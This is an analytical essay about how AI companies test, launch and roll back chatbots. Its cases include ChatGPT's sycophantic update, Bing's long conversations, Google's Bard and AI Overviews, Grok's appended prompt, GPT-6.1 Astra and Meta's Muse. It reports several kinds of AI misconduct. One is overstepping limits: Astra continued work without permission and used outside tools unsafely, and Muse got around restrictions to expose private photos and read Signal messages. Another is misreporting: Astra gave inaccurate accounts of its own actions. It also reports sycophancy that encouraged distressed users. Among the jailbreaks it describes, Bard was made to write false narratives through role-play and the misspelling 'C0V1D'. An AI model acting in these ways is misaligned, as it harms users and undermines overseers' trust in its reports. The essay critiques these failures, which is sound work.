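OpenAI made a first set of promises in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a short statement issued after the rollback, and a longer set on 2 May. The public evidence on whether it has kept them is mixed.

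- OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it did. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better.
- It promised better A/B tests. In early live trials of GPT-5, it graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common among free users than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users.
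- It promised to test more kinds of behaviour. An addendum to the system card in October 2025 introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the default model before and after an update, as OpenAI reported.
- It promised users more control, and by late 2025 they could choose among several personalities.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have dated entries for changes as small as switching between accounts, but a list of features is weak evidence that OpenAI explains each model's faults.
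- It promised to give testers' judgement more weight and to let problems such as hallucination block a launch. Outsiders can hardly check this, and there is little public sign of the promised "alpha" phase for ordinary users.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, and a model should do well on a test that closely resembles its training. The live figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, though a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it in both models.

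The system card also reports that GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, two kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI said that the sexual content was of low severity and that another of its models did about as badly on hate speech, and it promised improvements. It released the model despite the measured decline, which may have been reasonable given the gains elsewhere.

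OpenAI had also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily than short-term feedback. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal honestly, but HH had done better on measures that included whether users returned daily.

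### Tests for failures that somebody has named

Critics of OpenAI's response object that it tests for particular failures only after they have caused trouble, so the next unfamiliar failure will get through. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica compares the process to whack-a-mole. Every new kind of feedback in training can change behaviour anywhere, so testers would have to retest the whole model each time. She doubts that any final set of tests could cover everything, because how people use chatbots keeps changing.

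sjadler (2025), a former head of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but questions what they would have shown.

In this case, though, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Writing at least one test for every rule in that document would have been a large but finite job. Those tests would not have covered behaviour that the rules leave out, which is why the testers' unease mattered.

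Lambert defends OpenAI. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them good, and thinks engineers naturally trust what they can measure. Models that feel slightly odd are common, and it is hard to say what is wrong with them. He considers the release a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users, and praises OpenAI's response. The episode lasted about three and a half days.

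Few models would ever come out if companies cancelled a release over every odd feeling, but OpenAI could have held the update for a week and graded a sample of the trial's conversations for excessive praise. The delay would have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT.

The quick reversal also did less than it seemed to. OpenAI said the restored version, known internally as GG, was more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further than GG, which dated from late March, because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases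 don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and they aren't limited to the few days when HH was live, but they make it hard to call the problem solved by the end of April.

### Waitlists and percentage rollouts

After a successful trial, a company can open the product to everyone at once or in steps. To open it in steps, it can admit people from a waitlist in batches or use a percentage rollout, which moves a random 1% of users to the new version, then perhaps 5%, 25% and finally everyone. A random 1% is more like the public than the enthusiasts on a waitlist are, but most people in it won't know that anything has changed.

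Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and the chatbot holds ten million conversations a day. The company notices the fault after ten cases and needs two more days to act. If everyone has the new version, the first ten cases arrive in under three hours, and another 200 follow before the company acts. If 1% of users have it, the first ten cases take ten days to appear, but only two more follow.

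The smaller step therefore reduces the total from 210 cases to 12, but only if the company waits ten days before the next step. OpenAI moved all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users to the April update in two days, then monitored it closely for two more days. A gradual rollout at that speed can catch a crash or an overloaded server, but is unlikely to catch a change in the chatbot's personality.

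### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened its AI-powered Bing to a waitlist in February 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which the company had studied since late summer 2022. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that red teams first attacked the model on its own, then the finished product over many rounds. Other testers looked for faults without simulating attacks.

People in more than 169 countries took part in the preview. After a week, 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI answers were thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. According to *Bing Unbound*, Bing told a Verge reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams, and told a New York Times reporter, "You're married, but you love me".

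With each user prompt, the software also sent the model the recent conversation and some search results. As a chat grew, the model had more earlier text to respond to. Microsoft thought this could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to adopt the user's tone. An hour of strange questions could therefore produce strange replies, even if each question was harmless.

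On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic and the software cleared the earlier conversation. The limit needed no retraining, so it took effect at once. Microsoft said most people found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The trouble could start at 15 exchanges, or 30 messages if questions and replies count separately, so the share of chats at risk was probably larger than 1%.

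Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 because many users wanted longer chats. It said that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it was running an open preview to find such uses. By 8 March the limits were 10 and 120, according to Digital Trends. Microsoft (2023) announced that the waitlist ended on 4 May. Raising the limits in steps let the company watch slightly longer conversations before it allowed much longer ones.

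Microsoft's explanation is partly fair. A tester checking search answers has little reason to chat for two hours, as some users did, and the company had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for "social entertainment". But Microsoft could have thought of testing 30 questions in a row without the public's help. By April, it had a program that played a user and held simulated conversations with Bing. A version that held longer conversations would have taken little work to add before the preview.

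The preview also informed Microsoft's work on groundedness. After the first week, the company planned to give the model four times as much search material for questions on topics such as figures in financial reports. By April, its early evaluations suggested that unsupported answers were more common for calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. Microsoft published no rates, so outsiders could not tell how much the extra material helped.

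Long conversations remained a weak point for chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" during long conversations. That October, the head of a Stanford lab that had tested GPT-5 found it much better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but said it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made the safeguards more reliable. Limiting conversations to five exchanges would remove most of the risk, but it would also prevent much of what people use ChatGPT for.

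### AI Overviews and the joke about rocks

Google ran a much longer trial before it launched AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its search results. Volunteers had tried an earlier version for about a year before Google released the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Google had also red-teamed the feature, run it on samples of typical queries and tested it on a share of live search traffic, according to *AI Overviews*, the company's account of what followed the launch.

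Within days, people were sharing bad answers. Fortune (2024) reported that these included advice to add an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce and a reply to a reporter that "eating the right rocks can be good for you". Google pointed out that some widely shared screenshots were fake, but accepted that others were real.

The AI Overview gave the rock advice in response to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google says practically nobody had searched for this before, so a sample of typical queries would not have contained it. Few serious pages discuss eating rocks, but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it. The AI Overview "faithfully linked" to that page, in Google's words. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum.

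A groundedness test would have passed the rock answer, since an identified source supported it. To prevent that answer, Google had to judge whether the source was serious and whether the question should get an AI answer. A groundedness test could have caught a different error, in which the source did not support the claim. According to Fortune (2024), AI Overviews said several US presidents had graduated from a school long after their deaths, when the school's page was listing alumni who shared their names.

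Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and showed fewer overviews for queries where they had not been helpful. These changes address groups of queries, which is more useful than correcting only the rock answer.

Google also reported that users were more satisfied with search results that had AI Overviews, and that the feature was about as accurate as its older "featured snippets", but it gave no accuracy figure. It said that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure false answers. It also counts each query once, no matter how many people searched for it.

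These failures depended partly on the launch, so a trial with volunteers was unlikely to find them. Once the first odd answers spread, people went looking for more, and some invented nonsensical searches to produce them. A question nobody had asked in a year of testing could suddenly become popular.

### Grok's appended instructions

A company can invalidate its testing by changing a product after release. xAI says that it normally tests a new Grok model separately, then connects it to the @grok account on X and tests the whole system, including how the account's system prompt works with the kinds of people who post there. In July 2025, a software update appended old instructions to the prompt, so the results of those tests no longer applied. In its explanation, xAI doesn't say whether anyone ran the same tests on the update.

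The old instructions told Grok not to be put off by the risk of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". After the antisemitic posts appeared, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and compared the results, a method called ablation. They concluded that these lines had made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its other values. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok was likely to reply with more of it.

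Bing had also tended to copy the user's tone, and ChatGPT's leaked prompt, if genuine, included an instruction to do something similar. Such an instruction can pass a test with polite testers, because the chatbot is polite in return. Testers have to try it with people who are angry, deluded or hateful.

xAI noticed bad replies the morning after the update and turned the @grok account's replies off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, some 16 hours after the change. It then deleted the instructions, replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and said it had added monitoring and further checks before release.

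There is some reason for caution about this account. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had also deliberately instructed Grok around the same time to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI blames only the old instructions, and outsiders can't rerun its experiments. In May 2025 it had already blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for Grok's unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

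Under either explanation, a company should run its fixed tests after every change to the prompt and give the change to a small share of users first. OpenAI similarly concluded from its own mistake that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### What a rollback requires

A company can't reverse a failure it hasn't noticed, and monitoring, like testing, can miss problems that nobody has decided to look for. OpenAI saw the complaints about HH within days because the flattery was blatant and users posted it publicly. It was slower to see the more serious conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

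The company also needs a working copy of an earlier version, including its system prompt, filters and software settings, because restoring the model alone wouldn't have fixed Grok. It needs enough computing capacity to switch hundreds of millions of people back without an outage. The earlier version must also be free of the fault, which GG was not. A team can find the last good version by storing several and running new tests on each. For ChatGPT, that would have meant running the new sycophancy test on GG before settling on it.

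If the company has no good version to return to, it can change the system prompt or turn the product off. Changing the prompt is faster than retraining the model, but OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that prompts have less effect on a model's output than further training. Turning the product off works immediately, but it is easier to justify for a bot on a social network than for a service that people rely on at work.

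Finally, someone must have the authority to roll back the release at any hour. The company can make this easier by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, if graders find twice the usual rate of sycophantic replies, the engineer on duty could restore the old version without asking anyone. Without such a rule, the people who approved the launch also have to decide whether it was a mistake, and they may have to do so while its usage figures still look excellent.

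### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only the chatbot's later replies. It can't undo medical advice that someone has already followed or delete copies of Grok's posts. A user who has come to believe over several weeks that they live in a simulation doesn't stop believing it when the model changes. After a serious failure, a company may therefore need to find the people affected and tell them which answers were unreliable. OpenAI's two accounts of the April update describe changes to its models and process, but no effort to contact users whom HH had encouraged in something dangerous.

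Withdrawing a version can also hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people should get at least several months' notice before losing access to a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

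That exception is too narrow. OpenAI officials privately said they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. By February 2026, a judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Yet one man said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and called its removal "evil". A harm can be too serious to allow several months' notice before withdrawing a model, even if it is far from catastrophic for the world. People who depend on the model may still need help with the change.

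OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after it first tried to. It had withdrawn the model's April update much faster, within a week of starting the rollout.

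## Testing against a launch date

Withdrawing a chatbot is hard once people rely on it, so it is better to find its faults before launch. But a company limits its time for testing by telling the public when to expect a product, as Google did with Bard in February 2023.

### Forty-three days

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's senior leadership had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal. On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, gave trusted testers access and told the public to expect it within weeks.

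Google promoted Bard with an animation in which a user asks which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries they could tell their nine-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The astronomer Grant Tremblay corrected this on Twitter the next day, in a post reproduced by Android Authority. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch (Fortune, 2023).

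Reuters reported the telescope mistake on 8 February, shortly before a Google event in Paris to present Bard. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 9% that day, cutting its market value by $100 billion (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). Microsoft had announced its new Bing the day before, so investors may also have been worried about competition.

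One wrong answer is very weak evidence of how often Bard was wrong. But Google picked this answer for an advertisement, and anyone there could have checked it with a search engine in a few minutes. A spokesperson told Fortune that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which Google was starting that week with its trusted testers. That misses the point a little, because checking one answer before publishing it doesn't take thousands of testers.

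Google's employees and outside testers then tried Bard for about six weeks after the announcement. On 21 March, Google began admitting people in the United States and Britain from a waitlist. According to Prakash, Pichai warned staff in a memo that users would surprise them and that "Things will go wrong". By then the public had been using ChatGPT for about four months and the new Bing for over a month.

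### "Please do not launch"

Bloomberg's investigation, published in April 2023, drew on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. Some of its claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis | Reply in the article |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar" | Screenshots of an internal discussion | None on this point |
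| Employees wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and that its scuba advice could kill | Quoted internal comments | None on this point |
| A message in February read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" | A quoted internal post that nearly 7,000 people viewed | None on this point |
| In March, Jen Gennai, the head of AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers |
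| Google told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of new AI products | Unnamed current and former workers | A spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority |

The messages are good evidence that people inside Google warned against the launch, but not of how often Bard failed, because Google had asked its whole staff to look for faults and the angriest comments were the most likely to reach a reporter. Many who saw the February message agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A published groundedness score would have helped settle the argument.

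Gennai's reply narrows the dispute over the risk evaluation, because she accepts that it took place and listed risks. She said she had added to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. As quoted by Bloomberg, she didn't say whether she changed the reviewers' conclusion before passing it on. If she did, the leaders may never have had a clear recommendation to wait. Otherwise, they launched despite having one, and she was only one of several people responsible.

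Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google's cloud business and areas such as biometrics and children. A product team under pressure to launch could easily skip a voluntary review or treat its result as advice. The responsible AI team had also lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs, in January's layoffs.

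The deadline did help testing in one way, because Bard's launch gave tens of thousands of Google employees one of the company's own chatbots to try, and they found many problems with it. Before the "code red", a former employee said, engineers could struggle to get access to Google's most advanced models and sometimes explored ideas on other companies' models instead.

### One hundred false stories

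The most systematic early test by outsiders after Bard opened was the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*. The campaign group listed 100 false and potentially harmful narratives on nine themes, including vaccines, climate change and antisemitism. Its researchers spent up to 15 minutes on each narrative, trying to get Bard to write text promoting it. They marked the result a fail if Bard produced the false content without a disclaimer, mixed if it added one, and a pass if it never produced the content.

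Bard failed on 78 narratives, had a mixed result on 18 and passed on 4. It usually refused or disagreed when researchers asked a simple question, but often complied when they asked it to play a character. Writing "C0V1D" instead of "Covid" also made it far more likely to comply. It produced a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust, with invented evidence.

Like the success rate of Anthropic's red-teamers, the 78% doesn't measure how often Bard gave ordinary users false answers. If each prompt had only a 10% chance of eliciting a false answer, a researcher who tried 15 prompts would get at least one about 79% of the time.

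The centre recorded a prompt and reply for each narrative but didn't state in its account how many attempts it made, so Bard could have resisted most of them. The differences between themes are also uncertain. Bard failed on all ten climate narratives and five of the ten about vaccines, but five failures in ten is consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

The centre also cites a test in which GPT-4 advanced all 100 false narratives chosen by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard used its own list, so the two results can't be used to rank the chatbots, but they suggest that Google's competitors had the same problem.

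Still, the test shows how easily people could get around Bard's safeguards. At 15 minutes each, the 100 narratives took at most 25 hours of work, a tiny fraction of the time Google had asked its own staff to spend. Role-play was already a familiar way to attack chatbots, so Google may well have known about these weaknesses and decided it could fix them later.

These results concern safety, since the researchers got false content by asking for it. The employees' complaints are more relevant to groundedness, because someone who asks how to surface safely from a dive wants a true answer and has no reason to expect a false one.

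### Where the time goes

Six weeks may be too little time to fix a chatbot, because finding a fault is only the first step. The team has to collect enough reports to see a pattern, then triage them. Reading them all can take thousands of hours, so a team in a hurry would probably read only a sample and miss some rare but serious faults. Engineers then retrain the model, add a filter or change the system prompt. Finally, the team has to rerun all its tests, including those unrelated to the fault, because a change that stops bad medical advice might also make the chatbot refuse to discuss biology.

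Google hasn't published Bard's internal timetable, so this schedule is invented. Suppose each round takes ten days: three to collect reports, two to sort them, three to change the system and two to rerun the tests. Reports that miss the three-day cut-off wait for the next round. In 43 days, the team can finish four rounds, with three days left before the launch.

The team stops accepting reports for the fourth round on day 33. Testers can keep using the chatbot after that, but the team can't fix and retest anything they report in time for the launch. It can therefore use reports from almost a quarter of the testing period only to justify postponing the launch or to repair the product afterwards.

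Fixes can introduce new faults, and late fixes leave testers little time to notice those faults. Suppose testers hold 200,000 conversations in 43 days, or about 4,650 a day. Suppose also that a fix introduces a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and that testers report one case in 20. The table shows the chance that at least one report arrives before day 33.

| Round that introduces the fault | Day testers get the fix | Days until the last cut-off | Chance of a report in time |
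|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 23 | 41% |
| Second | 20 | 13 | 26% |
| Third | 30 | 3 | 7% |
| Fourth | 40 | None | 0% |

The fourth fix has passed the fixed set of tests, which covers faults that were already known. Testers have three days to try it. If they report a new fault, the company can launch with that fault, remove the fix and bring back the old fault, or postpone the launch.

A company could avoid this by making no changes after day 30 and only testing after that, but it would have to launch with faults it could have fixed in the fourth round. It could also save a day in each round by rerunning only half the tests, but it would be less likely to notice when a fix breaks something else. With a deadline, the team therefore has to choose between known faults and poorly tested fixes, even if everyone works as fast as they can.

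Whether to leave a fault, fix it or postpone the launch depends on the fault. If the chatbot gives the wrong scientific name for a houseplant, leaving the error in is probably safer than retraining the model three days before the launch. If it gives diving advice that could kill someone, the company should postpone. A simple filter that makes the chatbot decline questions about diving might be enough instead, because it changes little else and the team can test it in an afternoon.

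### Reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

OpenAI has faced similar accusations. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had set beforehand. One unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

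The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that employees and outside groups had only days to test some new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said there had been six months to test it. The article also relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both reports are mainly about tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, so they barely cover factual errors. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for tests that somebody has already designed. Automation may cut such a test from a month of manual work to an afternoon, and nothing is lost if the questions are the same and the grading is equally good. But automation does less to help an expert who needs a few weeks with a model to work out what might be wrong with it.

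The number of days is therefore a weak measure of how well a company tested its model. It would be more useful to know when the final version was ready, what the company changed after that, and which tests it reran.

### The word "experiment"

When Bard opened in March 2023, Google called it an experiment. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the launch announcement, used the word repeatedly. A pop-up in the product also used it and warned that Bard wouldn't always be right.

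The label did inform users. The announcement said that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave the example of a wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant. Bard also offered several drafts of many answers and had a "Google it" button that suggested searches for checking them, and Google limited the length of conversations. Admitting an error in the launch announcement was more candid than showing only good answers, and Google had already seen from the Webb advertisement what could happen when it presented a wrong answer as a good one.

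But in the same announcement, Hsiao and Collins didn't mention the "high bar for quality, safety and groundedness" that Pichai had promised six weeks earlier. They wrote that Google continued to focus on quality and safety, and described Bard as "grounded in Google's understanding of quality information". They didn't report any test results or say that Bard had reached the bar, so readers could not tell whether Google had met, lowered or dropped it.

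Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. Bloomberg did not name these employees, and motives are hard to establish. Google could have wanted both to warn people and to protect its reputation.

Whether Google ran Bard like an experiment is a better test of the label. A medical trial, for instance, has a question, a measure of success, and rules for stopping if patients come to harm. Google published none of these for Bard. The word would have meant something if Google had announced that it would admit a fixed number of people, check a sample of their answers, and pause if more than a certain share were unsupported. Users learned from the label only that they should expect mistakes, not how many or on which subjects.

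In July 2023, Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google in the UK, said that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information" and advised users to check every result with an ordinary search engine. Bard's homepage warned of "occasional imperfections" but didn't include this advice (Fortune, 2023). The "Google it" button made checking easy, but people who trust an answer have little reason to press it. In an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, some users dismissed warnings about errors because they trusted the government's name, and Google's name could easily have had the same effect.

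A label also can't protect people who never see it. The nine-year-old in Google's advertisement would have heard about the telescope from a parent, without seeing the pop-up.

### A voluntary review before release

In 2026, several releases waited for further checks. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Agencies would first use classified tests to measure how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. If the model exceeded a threshold, the government would get access to it for up to 30 days before the developer released it more widely.

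Accounts differ on when those 30 days fall. The Los Angeles Times says they come before public release, while Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, says they come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The difference could matter a lot to a company planning a launch, because if the partners get their own month with the model after the government does, the public could wait two months instead of one.

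The government was under time pressure too. Trump had been due to sign a similar order on 21 May but cancelled, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly lobbied against it the night before (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Mondaq reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. The final order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, so a company can legally decline the review.

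It may be difficult to refuse a government request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers on 26 June, before the review process was finished. It went along with the government's request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Earlier that month, after a government directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Anthropic took them offline only days after their public release.

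Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but objected that it gives the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models to review. He warned that a government could use this power against companies it dislikes, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Developers may also promise launch dates they can't keep, because without knowing the classified threshold they can't be sure in advance whether a model will need the extra month.

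The review wouldn't have helped with Bard, because it checks for dangerous cyber capabilities. The White House also said that it was not overseeing all new models. A chatbot that invents tax rules or medical advice could be released without anyone in government checking its answers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra misses OpenAI's bar

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

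In the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this wasn't safe, and reported its own actions inaccurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI hasn't named publicly. But it was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a trade-off, because a model that doesn't give up easily may also be less willing to stop and ask.

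This is a stronger case than OpenAI's promises of May 2025 that deception and hallucination could block a launch, because here a company gave up a planned release. It said the decision was partly due to how the model described its own work. A false statement such as "I ran the tests and they passed" can do as much damage as a false statement about the world, and may be harder for a user to check. The public rarely learns of such decisions. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, no developer had cancelled a release.

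Outsiders still don't know the pass mark or how far below it the model fell. The decision may also have been easier for OpenAI than a delay would have been for Google in 2023. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, while they waited. Google had no public chatbot, and investors had just punished it for a mistake in an advertisement. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining how its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and another incident could have hurt it more than a missed launch. The decision was still sensible, but it gives little reason to expect the same restraint from a company that is behind its competitors.

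### Meta's Muse before and after the delay

In April 2026, Meta delayed the release of Muse to make it more secure. Muse is an agent, a program that can send emails, make payments and use other apps on someone's behalf. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had allowed the company to "hit the minimum bar" for giving Muse to the public, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026).

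Employees were still finding serious faults in the week of the launch. One reported that Muse had got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos after a request to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Muse also drew praise, including from someone who had used it to organise a honeymoon. Meta hasn't published the minimum bar, so outsiders can't tell whether these faults were supposed to count against meeting it.

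A week after the launch, Zuckerberg cited the delay as evidence that companies can slow down when necessary without an agreement to do so. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and because companies face significant liability for harm.

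Events in the first two months counted against this argument. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees said Muse had sent them messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One had been chatting with Muse about fishing, the weather and the tides when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never told it about any bank account and feared the accounts were someone else's. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she hadn't knowingly given Muse access to it. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

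The bank balances could be a leak or a hallucination. A user who sees two precise figures can't tell whether they came from a stranger's account or were invented, and the two faults need different repairs. Meta could find out by comparing the figures with what its system had retrieved, which is the same check used in a groundedness test. The notification setting is simpler because somebody chose that default, and a test on an ordinary Android phone with Signal installed should have exposed the problem before the launch.

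The delay may still have been worthwhile, since Muse could have been much worse in April. Internal posts can't show how common the failures were among users. But people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by November, before most of them could have known about these complaints. Customers can't punish a careless company until they learn what went wrong, and by then the company may already have their data.

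### Does early release teach more?

Google said it opened Bard when it did to get feedback from more people, which Hsiao and Collins called "the next critical step" in improving it. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) similarly argued that companies need a period of experimental public testing to polish their products, though it accepted that Bard might be a long way from ready.

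This argument has some merit. Microsoft learned from the public how Bing behaved in long conversations, and Google might have tested AI Overviews for another year without anyone asking how many rocks to eat. Waiting can also do harm. If Bard was safer than competing chatbots, as some Google employees believed, holding it back left people using less safe ones. But Google didn't publish a comparison to support this, and anyone who wanted a reliable fact in March 2023 could still use a search engine.

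The argument works best for faults that a company can't find by itself, and is much weaker for faults that testers have already reported. Google's employees had told the company that Bard got simple facts wrong, and its launch announcement contained one such error. Public users could supply more examples for training, but Google didn't need them to discover the problem.

The company needs only a limited number of users to find even unknown faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations and users report it one time in 20. After 600,000 conversations, the company has a 95% chance of having received at least one report, and about 60 people have encountered the fault. If it then opens the chatbot to everyone and the public holds ten million conversations a day, about 1,000 people will encounter the fault every day. The company will learn little more from them than how common the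 fault is and whether a repair has worked.

This supports Google's decision to start with a waitlist, which kept the first group smaller than a full launch would have, but not opening the waitlist on day 43 if another round of repairs would have fixed faults Google already knew about. The first users bore the risk of those faults, while Google and later users got most of the benefit from the corrections. People who signed up had read that Bard was an experiment, but they hadn't seen Google employees' warnings about its advice on flying and diving, which would have given them a better idea of what they were agreeing to.
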